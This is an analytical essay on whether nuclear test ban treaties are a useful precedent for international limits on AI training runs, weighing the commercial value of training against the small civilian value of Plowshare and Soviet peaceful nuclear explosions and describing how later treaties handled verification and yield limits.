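# Commercial value as a difference between limits on AI training and nuclear test bans

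## What a nuclear test and an AI training run each produce

A nuclear test ban is an agreement among states not to set off nuclear explosions, or not to set them off in certain places or above a certain size. Governments signed three such treaties, in 1963, 1974 and 1996. A limit on AI training would forbid firms and states from running the largest computations that produce AI models. Proponents often cite nuclear arms control, including test bans, as evidence that rival states can agree to stop a dangerous technical activity. A common reply is that nuclear tests and training runs have very different value outside the military. A test yields knowledge about a weapon, while a training run yields a product that firms sell to businesses and the public.

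### Nuclear tests and the treaties that limit them

A nuclear test is the explosion of a nuclear device to observe the results. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), the United States tested to prove that weapons worked as designed, improve designs, learn how explosions affect military equipment and check that weapons were safe. The useful output was measurements. In the Diamond Sculls test of July 1972, for example, radiation from an explosion in a Nevada tunnel traveled 2,000 feet down a pipe to chambers holding the experiments, and fast-closing doors stopped the debris that followed. The explosion destroyed the device, and the readings had no buyer outside the weapons program.

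Between July 1945 and September 1992, the United States detonated 1,149 nuclear devices in 1,054 tests, some of them conducted jointly with Britain. The department classes 890 of the detonations as weapons related, 100 as studies of weapons effects and 88 as safety experiments. Only 36, about 3 percent, belonged to Plowshare, the American program of peaceful nuclear explosions for civilian purposes such as digging canals or freeing natural gas. Several tests on the weapons list also served Plowshare, so the true share is a little higher. The government closed the program at the end of 1975 for economic and environmental reasons.

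The 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limits American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions everywhere, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. So far 178 states have ratified it, including only 35 of the 44, according to a statement published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan. The nine that have not include the United States, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

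Weapons development continued after the 1963 treaty, which allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border (FCDO, 1964). The United States conducted 705 of its 1,054 tests from 1964 onward, all of them underground, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's yearly counts.

### Training runs, FLOP and inference

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Before training, the parameters are close to random. During training, computers pass text or other data through the model one fragment at a time, compare its prediction with the fragment that came next, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers usually then add stages in which the model attempts tasks and the computers adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. "Training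 run" here means all the computation, including these later stages, that produces a model or makes an existing one more capable. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far.

The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One such operation, an addition or a multiplication, is a FLOP (for "floating-point operation"). A rule of thumb for the first and best understood stage of training is

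total FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of text fragments, or tokens, in the training data. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Later stages add to the total.

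Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. It needs only the prediction step, so the same model uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and after 30 trillion tokens it has used as much arithmetic as its training did. Firms sell external inference, meaning inference for paying customers and other outside users, by subscription or by the token. The training run itself earns nothing, so the firm has to recover its cost through inference before a competitor's better model draws customers away. Copying the parameters costs almost nothing, so a single run can supply as many customers as the firm has chips to serve.

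### The argument from commercial value

Written out in steps, the case against using test bans as a precedent goes like this:

1. Test bans required their parties to give up little civilian value.
2. Limits on training would require firms and states to give up a great deal of it.
3. Parties accept a limit more readily when they give up less.
4. So the test bans are weak evidence that limits on training are attainable.

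The opening premise is a historical claim, and Plowshare's share of American detonations supports it. However, a government's willingness to sign a test ban is influenced by the value it expects at the time, and some officials in the 1960s expected a good deal from peaceful explosions.

Premise 2 is an economic claim, and whether it is true depends on the limit. Under a rule against new training runs above some size, a firm could still sell its finished models. It would lose the income from better models it could have built, which may be large but is not all of its revenue. This loss is called the cost of restraint, meaning how much less a firm or state has under a limit than it would have had without one.

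Premise 3 is a political claim and holds only with other things equal, because parties also weigh what they gain. The National Archives' *Treaty banning nuclear weapon tests in the atmosphere, in outer space* reproduces the preamble to the 1963 agreement, in which the three original parties said they wanted to end radioactive contamination of the environment, a benefit their own citizens could appreciate. Having hardly any commerce at stake was not enough to secure a complete ban. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty.

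In 1963 the nuclear powers gave up little civilian value and rather little military value, since their laboratories could keep testing underground, as those 705 later tests show. The treaty that would end all testing is still not in force after thirty years because it lacks nine required ratifications. The limits that did take effect required little sacrifice of either kind, so the precedent is weaker than the commercial argument alone suggests. This does not show that limits on training are out of reach, because success in an easy case is little evidence either way about a hard one.

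### Distinguishability and integration

Apart from lost income, commercial value can also hinder an agreement by complicating inspection. The fullest account of this is *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 article by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe. They observe that almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, so "dual use" alone explains little, and they replace it with two variables.

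Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones or, for a limit on training, forbidden uses from permitted ones. When it is low, states need more monitoring to catch cheating. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy and military activity. When it is high, inspectors will also see much that they didn't come to check, including trade secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreement to be easiest when a technology is highly distinguishable and not very integrated. When it is hard to distinguish and highly integrated, states need intrusive inspection, but it would reveal too much for them to allow it. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". They tested their theory on 24 weapon technologies and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost all of those in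 the dead zone.

Limits on missile silos are much easier to verify than limits on biotechnology. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched satellites and nuclear missiles with the same boosters from the same facilities. The United States wanted to inspect both before it would accept a freeze on missiles, the Soviet Union refused, and the 1964 talks failed. Within a few years the missiles had moved into hardened silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open pads. American analysts could then tell them apart in satellite photographs, the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in the 1970s. Long-range rockets also had few other uses, so checking on them revealed little about anything else. Biotechnology has neither advantage. Daley notes that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may hold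 valuable processes that have nothing to do with weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification, though disputes over export controls and biodefense also contributed to that.

Nuclear explosions have very low integration, since hardly anyone uses them for anything. Their distinguishability depends on the wording of the ban. If a treaty permits explosions for civilian purposes, monitors have to judge what a given device was for, but if it forbids all nuclear explosions, they only have to establish that one took place. The 1996 treaty forbids them all. Its Article I, as given in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), covers weapon tests "or any other nuclear explosion". The 1963 treaty uses almost the same words for the environments it covers. Drafters could make the bans this broad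 because they ruled out so little civilian use.

Daley writes that training clusters, the halls of linked chips used for large runs, sit "uneasily between the cases" of silos and biotechnology. Outsiders can find a cluster because it is a large industrial installation that draws a great deal of power and depends on a concentrated supply chain. They have more trouble telling what it is doing at a given moment, because the same chips may serve customers, permitted research, intelligence analysis or a forbidden run. A monitor who looked closely enough to tell could also learn how quickly a state can mobilize computing power and how a leading laboratory organizes its work. Integration is therefore high, and distinguishability is moderate at best.

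Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic about military AI. They put it in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face insurmountable obstacles. That forecast goes beyond their data, which cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them but not enabling technologies, the category in which they place AI. They are also considering how to tell a military system from a civilian one by its code. A limit on training applies to the size of a run, whoever will use the result, and size leaves traces in chips and electricity. The missile case also shows that distinguishability can change a good deal within ten years.

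### Who draws the contrast, and who discounts it

Aaron Scher, who has drafted a treaty with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), concedes much of the argument that commercial value sets AI apart from nuclear weapons. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (2025), he notes that governments own nuclear weapons whereas private companies build AI, and that the AI market is much larger than the markets earlier treaties closed. He bases the market comparison on the ozone-destroying chemicals covered by the 1987 Montreal Protocol, not on nuclear testing. The market for those chemicals was about $10 billion, compared with a stock market value of $4 trillion for the chipmaker Nvidia. The comparison is loose because a share price reflects many years of expected profit,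 and Scher's own estimate of the gap is closer to thirtyfold than to the four-hundredfold these figures give.

Scher answers this difficulty by arguing that superintelligence would harm its builder. A state with nuclear weapons gains an advantage over its opponents, he argues, but a state that builds a superintelligence with the wrong goals is destroyed along with everyone else. If he is right, states that refrain from building the most advanced systems give up much less than the market suggests, because they could never have obtained much of the expected benefit. But the argument gives states a reason for restraint only if they believe it, and Scher acknowledges that not everyone yet sees AI as dangerous. It also doesn't apply to the ordinary products that would come from training runs well short of superintelligence. His treaty would give up some of those too, because he wants to stop early,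 given that nobody knows where the danger begins.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper, draws the sharpest contrast. It compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions of arms control and finds AI the worst placed on all eight. Dasdan describes the value of nuclear weapons as "purely military" and that of AI as extreme in both the military and the economic domain. Three of the dimensions (strategic value, the inseparability of civilian from military use, and the convergence of economic with military motives) largely reflect the same fact, that AI is commercially useful, so the result is weaker evidence than the count of eight suggests. Dasdan also calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable" because it happens in software, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the physical size of a large computing cluster.

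Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and defends the comparison. She accepts the differences raised in the standard objections, including that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private firms lead its development and that people disagree about its risks, but denies that they make the comparison worthless. She argues that nuclear history supplies a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, shows which arrangements fail, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. None of this requires the two technologies to be alike, and discovering that a nuclear policy would not carry over is itself a lesson. Her defense is persuasive for these uses, but it does not support the inference that the commercial argument attacks, which is that states could stop training because they stopped testing.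 That inference requires states to give up about as much in both cases, and Hatz herself says that transferring a policy directly demands close similarity.

### Civilian nuclear power as the comparison

One might object that nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear testing, because it has customers and an industry behind it and states have still accepted limits on it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and kept the right to run reactors and even to produce reactor fuel, subject to international inspection. Vaynman and Volpe report that West German officials feared in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors for industrial espionage. West Germany accepted inspection anyway, partly because inspection could reassure the Soviet Union that it was not building a bomb.

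Critics of the nuclear comparison argue that AI is more widely useful and that its peaceful uses are harder to separate from harmful ones. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), whereas AI has uses in almost every sector. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that a country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and that no comparable boundary separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. They draw the nuclear line too sharply, because the plants that enrich fuel for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. This is why Vaynman and Volpe class the civilian and military uses of nuclear technology as hard to distinguish. They credit the treaty's success to the technology's narrow range of uses,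 which kept inspections tolerable.

The objection works well for a limit that lets a commercial activity continue under inspection, but less well for one that forbids the act that creates the product. An AI firm needs a training run to offer its customers a better model, whereas a utility can generate electricity for decades without anyone setting off a bomb. If a limit stopped new large runs but let firms keep selling finished models, the firms would at first be in roughly the same position as reactor operators. That would become less true as customers came to want more than the old models could do.

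## Finding out what peaceful nuclear explosions were worth

The first premise of the commercial argument, that test bans sacrificed little civilian value, would have surprised the physicists who started Plowshare. When Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956, Harold Brown of the weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, began to wonder whether nuclear explosives could dig another canal. The laboratory's scientists calculated that 520 explosions would cut a 160-mile canal through Israel's Negev desert, according to Distillations' *We're Going to Work Miracles* (2024). Brown proposed a conference, which took place in February 1957 and included 24 papers. That June the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which oversaw both nuclear weapons and civilian nuclear power, set up Plowshare, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program*.

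### What Plowshare promised

The hydrogen bomb made peaceful nuclear explosions look affordable. Much of its energy comes from fusing light elements, which cost far less than uranium or plutonium and leave almost no long-lived radioactivity. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, writes that this could cut both the cost of an explosive and the radioactivity from a given yield tenfold. A small fission charge still had to set off the fusion, so no design was completely clean.

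Edward Teller, who was directing Livermore by the end of 1958, pressed hardest for the program. His plans for the next two years included two harbors in Alaska, a canal across the Alaska Peninsula, a channel through a Pacific reef, and ways to extract oil from tar sands and shale. He told an Anchorage newspaper, "If your mountain is not in the right place, just drop us a card" (quoted in Pell, 2023, *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives?*).

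Companies also took part. The Santa Fe Railway and California's highway department studied using about 22 explosions to blast a cutting through mountains. Columbia Gas wanted an underground gas store in Pennsylvania, and El Paso Natural Gas, Austral Oil and CER Geonuclear sponsored experiments to free natural gas from dense rock. In 1974 GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that by the AEC's estimate private firms had spent about $46 million on the gas work, compared with $33.7 million from the AEC. The firms evidently saw some chance of a return, since they put in more than half the money.

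### What the American trials produced

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* lists 27 tests between December 1961 and May 1973. It counts 35 detonations in these tests, while the department's general register counts 36. Fifteen of the tests served mainly to develop the explosives, six were excavation experiments and three were attempts to produce gas. The other three examined how explosions behave in salt, in carbonate rock and along a tunnel.

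Sedan, in July 1962, was the largest excavation test. A 104-kiloton device 635 feet under the Nevada desert threw out more than 10 million tonnes of earth and left a crater 1,280 feet wide and 330 feet deep. The test succeeded as a demonstration of digging, but it also produced more fallout than any other Plowshare test. Radioactive iodine turned up in milk in Utah, and winds carried detectable debris as far as Illinois.

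No harbor or canal was built. Chariot, the plan for a harbor at Cape Thompson in Alaska, stalled in 1962 after biologists found that lichen there was already collecting fallout from distant weapons tests. The local Inupiat ate caribou that fed on the lichen. The commercial case was also weak, because ice would have closed the harbor for nine months of the year and the coal it was supposed to ship was far away.

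In 1964 Congress authorized $17.5 million to study a new sea-level canal across Central America. Fallout forecasts suggested that up to 30,000 people might have to leave their homes. In its final report in 1970, the study commission advised the government not to count on nuclear excavation. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the commission also expected the existing Panama Canal to have enough capacity until 1995.

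Extracting natural gas was the use of peaceful nuclear explosions that came closest to being commercial. A deep explosion leaves a cavity whose roof soon collapses, forming a tall chimney of rubble surrounded by cracked rock. Gas trapped in dense rock can then flow into a space hundreds of feet across, instead of an ordinary well a few inches wide. The AEC and its partners tried this three times. The table below gives the costs and gas volumes GAO reported. Its last row multiplies the gas volume by 23 cents per thousand cubic feet, roughly the wellhead price of conventional gas from newer Rocky Mountain wells.

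| | Gasbuggy | Rulison | Rio Blanco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and date | New Mexico, December 1967 | Colorado, September 1969 | Colorado, May 1973 |
| Yield | 29 kilotons | 40 kilotons | three of 33 kilotons |
| Cost | $5.7 million | $8 million | $8.4 million |
| Share paid by industry | 40 percent | 80 percent | 85 percent |
| Gas forecast before the shot (billion cubic feet) | 3.7 | 1.7 to 7.1 | 20 to 25 |
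| Estimate after testing (billion cubic feet) | 0.9 | 2 to 6 | none by early 1974 |
| Value of the gas at 23 cents | $0.2 million | $0.5 to $1.4 million | $4.6 to $5.8 million, if the forecast held |

The first two wells were each expected to produce at least five times as much gas as conventional wells nearby, as the physicists had predicted. But Gasbuggy's expected total was only a quarter of the forecast. At Rio Blanco, the first production tests drew gas from just one of the three chimneys, and the pressure fell quickly.

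All three wells also produced radioactive gas. The main contaminant was tritium, a form of hydrogen that filters cannot remove. A Livermore study calculated that customers who burned the gas, diluted with ordinary supplies, would receive an extra dose of less than 1 percent of natural background radiation. Nobody sold any of the gas, and the operators burned off what came up in the tests, which at Rulison was 450 million cubic feet, according to The Colorado Sun.

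### One gas shot as an investment

Rulison is the best case to work through, because engineers had tested the well and industry had paid for most of it. It cost $8 million, excluding the nuclear material and federal salaries. If the well eventually yielded 6 billion cubic feet, the top of the revised range, the sales would come to

6,000,000 thousand cubic feet × $0.23 = $1.38 million

or about 17 percent of the cost. At the bottom of the range they would cover 6 percent. A National Science Foundation study that Distillations cites reached much the same result, with a cost of nearly $11 million and at most $1.5 million worth of gas.

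This sum does not account for the delay in receiving the money. Regulators at the time allowed gas producers a return of 15 percent a year. If the $1.38 million arrived in equal parts over twenty years, an investor who required that return would have paid only about $430,000 for it at the start. Wells produce the most in their early years, so the true figure would be somewhat higher, but still a small fraction of $8 million.

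Rulison was an experiment, and a routine well would have cost less for the gas it produced. A government and industry task force estimated the costs of a routine well in 1973, and GAO rechecked its figures. The task force assumed that each well in Colorado's Piceance Basin, where Rulison and Rio Blanco took place, would use five explosives. The AEC had priced a 100-kiloton explosive at $450,000, and explosives made up about half of the investment, which implies roughly $4.5 million per well. At 23 cents per thousand cubic feet, a well would need to produce almost 20 billion cubic feet to recover that investment. The program's most hopeful forecast was 20 to 25 billion, for Rio Blanco, so a well that met it would have broken even before interest.

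The task force also calculated the price at which investors would earn their 15 percent. For the Green River Basin in Wyoming, it came to 66 cents per thousand cubic feet in 1980, plus 10 cents to clean the gas and dispose of radioactive water. One gas company projected a price of 29 cents for conventional gas that year. But officials expected conventional gas to run short, and synthetic gas made from coal would have cost $1.05 to $1.40. Nuclear gas therefore had a possible market if the shortage came, the cracks in the rock stayed open, and engineers learned to fire several explosives in one well, minutes apart. Nobody had yet shown that such firing was possible, and federal experts disagreed about whether the cracks at Gasbuggy and Rulison were already closing.

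The U.S. Department of Energy and the Nevada National Security Site, which now runs the old test range, both say that the program spent about $82 million on gas stimulation and that 25 years of production would recover 15 to 40 percent of it. That recovery estimate looks generous. Even the highest estimates for the three wells total only 32 billion cubic feet, which at 23 cents per thousand cubic feet is worth about 9 percent of $82 million. The official range must be based on higher gas prices or leave out some of the costs.

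### The larger Soviet program

The Soviet Union started later and ran a much larger program. Nordyke, who had directed an arms control center at Livermore, counts 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988. The World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* gives 124, plus 32 tests to develop the devices. *Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes*, a Livermore report from 1986, before Soviet records opened, estimated about 100. The totals differ partly because some tests set off several devices at once and others took place alongside weapons tests.

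Thirty-nine of the 122 explosions sent shock waves through the earth so that geologists could map its deep structure. Another 25 made underground cavities for storage, 21 stimulated oil or gas fields, 13 produced heavy elements and 10 moved earth. Five were attempts to seal burning or leaking gas wells.

The gas-well explosions are the clearest case of civilian value. In December 1963 drillers lost control of a well at Urtabulak in Uzbekistan, which burned for almost three years and wasted more than 12 million cubic meters of gas a day. In September 1966 engineers lowered a 30-kiloton device down a slanting hole to within about 35 meters of the well and set it off about 1,500 meters underground. The shock squeezed the well shut, and the flame went out 23 seconds later. The lost gas was worth nearly $100,000 a day at the American wellhead price, so an explosion that cost as much as Rulison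 would have paid for itself in about twelve weeks. Such an opportunity arose only five times in about fifteen years. Nordyke counts four of the five attempts as successes, though the World Nuclear Association lists one of those four, in Ukraine in 1972, as a failure.

Other uses had mixed results. Three projects in limestone and dolomite oil fields raised production 40 to 80 percent above earlier projections. At one of them, near Perm, radioactive material later spread to dozens of wells, and refineries in the region refused the oil. Cavities in salt gave gas plants cheap storage for corrosive liquids, but water leaked into six of the 23 made for the main gas fields. Two deep explosions created disposal wells that took in more than 23 million cubic meters of industrial waste. Nordyke judges this use highly successful and finds it curious that the ministries never repeated it elsewhere.

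Excavation also had disappointing results in the Soviet Union. Soviet planners wanted to use several hundred explosions to dig part of a canal that would carry northern river water toward the Caspian Sea, and estimated that this would cost a third to a half as much as ordinary digging. In 1971 they set off three 15-kiloton devices placed in a row in wet ground on the proposed route. The trench was longer and wider than they expected, but its sides slumped until it was only 10 to 15 meters deep. The government had abandoned the canal by the mid-1980s, mainly because of concerns about its effects on climate and rivers.

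These results should be discounted somewhat, because most come from the ministry that ran the explosions. The savings it reported in rubles are based on official prices and leave out much of the cost of contamination. The program ended when the Soviet Union stopped all nuclear testing in 1989 in support of a worldwide ban. Engineers had set off explosions in oil and gas fields as late as 1987, so the Soviet Union gave up something of value when it stopped.

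### Contamination, competition and opposition

Even perfectly clean gas from Rulison would have repaid at most a sixth of the cost. This contradicts the usual explanation, that the American effort failed because of radioactivity. The World Nuclear Association, for example, states that the gas wells produced enough to be commercially viable had tritium not made the gas unsalable. Accounts differ on why the gas was not sold. Pell writes that the AEC would not let Austral sell it, while GAO noted in 1974 that nobody had yet applied to sell it. An official at one interested gas company told the auditors that the company would wait until commercial development looked imminent. Contamination hurt the prospects of future wells more, because it added costs and required new licensing rules.

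Competition from ordinary methods is a stronger explanation. Drillers could also crack dense rock by pumping in fluid at high pressure, a method called hydraulic fracturing. The task force expected this to produce gas in the Green River Basin for 63 cents, slightly less than the nuclear price of 66 cents, which excluded 10 cents for cleaning. When GAO varied the assumptions, the nuclear price ranged from 51 cents to $1.10 and the hydraulic price from 63 to 89 cents, so nuclear wells were cheaper only if everything went well. The hydraulic estimate was also uncertain, since nobody had tried large-scale fracturing in these formations and the federal government had spent nothing on it before the 1974 budget year. Still, investors had little reason to use nuclear explosives when hydraulic fracturing needed none and had a narrower range of costs.

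The public objected throughout. Columbia Gas gave up its Pennsylvania project in 1968, within three months of a hostile public meeting. Opponents failed in court to stop Rulison and Rio Blanco, but in 1974 Colorado voters passed a measure requiring a statewide vote before any further nuclear detonation, according to Aspen Journalism's *The Western Slope's nuclear fracking legacy*.

Opposition was more serious, and a political fight hard to avoid, because the technique would be profitable only if operators used it hundreds or thousands of times. The task force estimated that operators would need 29,680 explosions of 100 kilotons each to recover 40 to 50 percent of the gas in the Rocky Mountain formations. That is about 26 times as many explosions as the United States has ever set off for all purposes. The AEC's own plan for full development was smaller, at 400 to 1,400 detonations, according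 to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Rio Blanco Goes Ahead Despite Environmental Challenges*. Before Rio Blanco, everyone within about 7.5 miles had to leave for the day, and a commercial program would have repeated such evacuations across the region for decades.

### Did the test bans keep the payoff low?

Limits on testing might have caused the poor results by preventing the trials that would have made peaceful explosions worthwhile. If so, governments gave up more civilian value than the record suggests. The evidence on this differs between gas and excavation projects.

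Deep gas shots were legal under the 1963 treaty. Of the 27 Plowshare tests, 23 took place after governments signed it, including all three gas experiments. The rock, the price of gas and the cost of the explosives held the gas wells back. Domestic law was also an obstacle, because only the AEC could set off nuclear explosives, and bills to let it sell the service commercially failed in 1968, 1969 and 1972. But the AEC could still have provided explosions for a few more trials at industry's expense. One company wanted a further test in 1973, with five explosives in a single well, but the AEC had not decided whether to ask for funds. By 1976 a federal energy official was describing nuclear gas stimulation as "not commercially attractive", so forgoing it meant giving up little commercial value.

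Excavation is a harder case, because the treaty may have suppressed some of its value. The moratorium of 1958 to 1961 delayed the first trials. An explosion that opens a crater always releases some radioactivity, so after 1963 any large project near a border risked breaking the treaty. Debris from one small Nevada test in 1965 nearly drifted into Canada. American engineers carried out five more excavation tests after the treaty, all in Nevada, but never dug a full-size harbor or canal, so nobody found out what one would cost.

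Other evidence suggests that the loss was not large. Chariot failed a year before the treaty. The Soviet Union had signed the same treaty but interpreted it loosely. Its first excavation shot, in 1965, sent debris as far as Japan, and the United States complained without further consequence. Soviet engineers also faced far less public opposition and had no private investors to satisfy. They still built only one lasting reservoir, which waters cattle in Kazakhstan, and fired their last excavation shot in 1974. If peaceful explosions had been highly profitable wherever governments allowed them, the Soviet program should have grown into an industry, but it yielded only a few specialized uses.

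The governments that negotiated the 1963 treaty had almost none of this evidence. The Sedan test had taken place only thirteen months before they signed, the first gas shot was four years away, and the Soviet program had not begun. Congress paid for the canal study a year after the treaty, which suggests that many American officials still expected nuclear digging to work. The United States therefore accepted a risk to a technology it thought might be valuable, while keeping the right to explode devices underground. When negotiators agreed on a complete ban in 1996, they knew they were giving up little of commercial value. By contrast, firms were already earning money from trained AI models before governments had agreed on any limit on training.

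## What happened when test limits made room for peaceful explosions

Between 1963 and 1996, negotiators of five treaties had to decide what to do about peaceful nuclear explosions. Each time, the difficulty was that a device for digging a canal is physically a bomb. The State Department's *PNE Treaty* finds "no essential distinction" between the two technologies. The same laboratories worked on both. Livermore designed weapons and ran Plowshare research, and according to the World Nuclear Association, the Soviet weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 adapted military devices for civilian jobs. Firing such a device shows its makers whether the design works and how much energy it releases, which is much of what they would want to know from a weapon test.

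An exemption for civilian explosions can therefore fail even when nobody lies. Inspectors have some chance of catching a weapon test disguised as a civilian project. But a state may also learn something about weapons from a genuine civilian project, and inspections can't undo that.

### The 1963 limit on debris

The 1963 treaty has no exemption for civilian explosions, and its ban on explosions in outer space ruled out some civilian ideas. One was Orion, a project General Atomics began in 1958 to propel spacecraft by setting off nuclear charges behind them. The World Nuclear Association writes that the treaty removed most of the impetus for Orion, which ended in 1965.

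The treaty forbids an underground explosion only if its radioactive debris leaves the territory of the country that set it off (Atomic Archive, *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*). Monitors could look for debris beyond the border without needing to know what an explosion was for. But deeply buried weapon tests usually release much less radioactive debris than the crater explosions used to dig canals, so the rule restricted canal building more than weapons development.

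The clause sets no minimum amount of debris, but Pell reports that the AEC held that only radioactivity above internationally accepted standards would violate it. The United States thought the Soviet crater shot of 1965 was a weapon test and complained about the debris. The complaint had no consequences, perhaps because both governments wanted to keep nuclear excavation possible.

### Sharing the benefits without the device

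The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required states without nuclear weapons to give up all nuclear explosives, including peaceful ones, which many governments still thought might become valuable. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), the Soviet Union insisted on compensation, and the result was Article V. Under this article, states without nuclear weapons would receive the "potential benefits" of peaceful explosions. The price of the devices was to be as low as possible and exclude research and development costs. A state could arrange an explosion through an international body or directly with a nuclear power.

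Only the five recognized nuclear powers would carry out the explosions. A customer would get the civilian benefit, such as a harbor or a gas well, without handling the device, so it would learn little about building one. The supplier might still learn something of military use, but the treaty did not limit the suppliers' weapon tests anyway.

No state without nuclear weapons ever requested an explosion, so nobody found out whether the arrangement would work. The promise was still useful in 1968 because it let governments give up the technology without first agreeing on whether it would prove useful.

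### India's explosion and the 1974 treaty

India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the explosion peaceful. The World Nuclear Association notes that the test was not part of any civilian program.

That July the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* explains that they settled for a limit of 150 kilotons on weapon tests because they still disagreed about whether a complete ban needed on-site inspection. Article III left peaceful explosions to a separate agreement, partly for a technical reason. Each side would estimate the other's yields from distant seismic records, and the same yield produces a stronger or weaker signal depending on the rock. The two governments therefore planned to confine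 weapon tests to named sites and exchange geological data about them, along with the yields of a few past explosions. That information would be of limited help in estimating the yield of an explosion for a canal project in unfamiliar rock far from those sites. Without further rules, a state could have exploded a device above the limit outside its test sites and claimed it was for engineering.

Indian newspapers took the separate treatment as support for their government's distinction between peaceful explosions and weapon tests. In *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts*, the State Department told American diplomats to answer that a state without nuclear weapons cannot learn to make peaceful explosions without acquiring a device it could use as a weapon.

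The telegram also explained why the two superpowers might still have an exemption. A state with an advanced arsenal learns little more from an ordinary explosion. It would normally need sophisticated designs and instruments to improve its weapons, and a treaty could include ways to check that a civilian project was not a cover for such work. A state at an early stage, however, gains weapons capability from any explosion, "regardless of motives or intentions". This argument suited the two governments that would keep the exemption, but it is technically reasonable. It also means that the safety of an exemption can depend on what the user already knows.

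### Yield limits in the 1976 treaty

American and Soviet negotiators began work on a separate agreement for peaceful explosions in October 1974, and the two countries signed the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty in May 1976. The World Nuclear Association considers the planned Soviet canal toward the Caspian a major reason for the agreement, because the Soviet Union wanted to avoid accusations that the canal's many explosions broke the 1963 treaty.

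The two sides classified explosions by location, which spared them from defining a peaceful device. Any explosion at a declared weapon test site counted as a weapon test, whatever its purpose, and any underground explosion elsewhere had to meet the rules for peaceful ones. NTI's *PNE Treaty Text* (1976) limits a single peaceful explosion to 150 kilotons, the same as a weapon test. The negotiators had looked for a way to permit larger ones without giving away a military benefit but found none, according to the State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*. They agreed to reconsider the question at an unspecified time, but raising the limit would have required an amendment.

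A canal requires rows of devices fired almost together, so the treaty has separate rules for groups. It defines a group as a set of explosions in which successive ones are no more than five seconds apart and all the devices can be connected by a chain of straight lines, each no longer than 40 kilometers. A group's total yield may reach 1,500 kilotons as long as no single explosion exceeds 150. Soviet planners had considered firing up to 20 devices at once with a total yield of 3,000 kilotons, an average of 150 each. The treaty would have allowed devices of that average size, but only 10 at a time.

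The protocol, the technical part of the treaty, also sets a minimum depth:

depth in meters ≥ 30 × Y^(1/3.4)

where Y is the planned yield in kilotons. A 150-kiloton device had to be at least 131 meters down. The Sedan device, at 104 kilotons, would have needed 118 meters and lay at 194. The largest Soviet peaceful explosion, the 140-kiloton crater shot of 1965, would have needed 128 meters and took place at 178. The depth rule thus left room for excavation, but the treaty also repeated the obligation to comply with the 1963 ban on debris crossing borders.

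### Inspection and measurement

The negotiators made checks stricter as the total yield rose, because larger groups offered more opportunities to cheat. Explosions in a group overlap in distant seismic records. One oversized device, or an additional device that nobody had declared, might therefore go unnoticed. The protocol signed in 1976 set these requirements:

| Planned total yield | What the other side could do |
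|---|---|
| Up to 100 kilotons | Monitor from a distance, using data it received on purpose, location, date, yield and rock |
| Over 100, up to 150 kilotons | Also send observers to check the site and the rock, if both sides agreed that this was needed |
| Over 150, up to 500 kilotons (groups only) | Send observers by right and measure the yield of each explosion |
| Over 500, up to 1,500 kilotons (groups only) | Also set up seismometers around the site to detect undeclared explosions |

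Workers measured an explosion's yield by lowering sensors and cables into the same hole as the device and recording how fast the shock wave moved through the nearby rock. A more powerful explosion drives a faster wave at a given distance. This method avoided much of the uncertainty in seismic estimates, which depend on all the rock between the explosion and a distant station.

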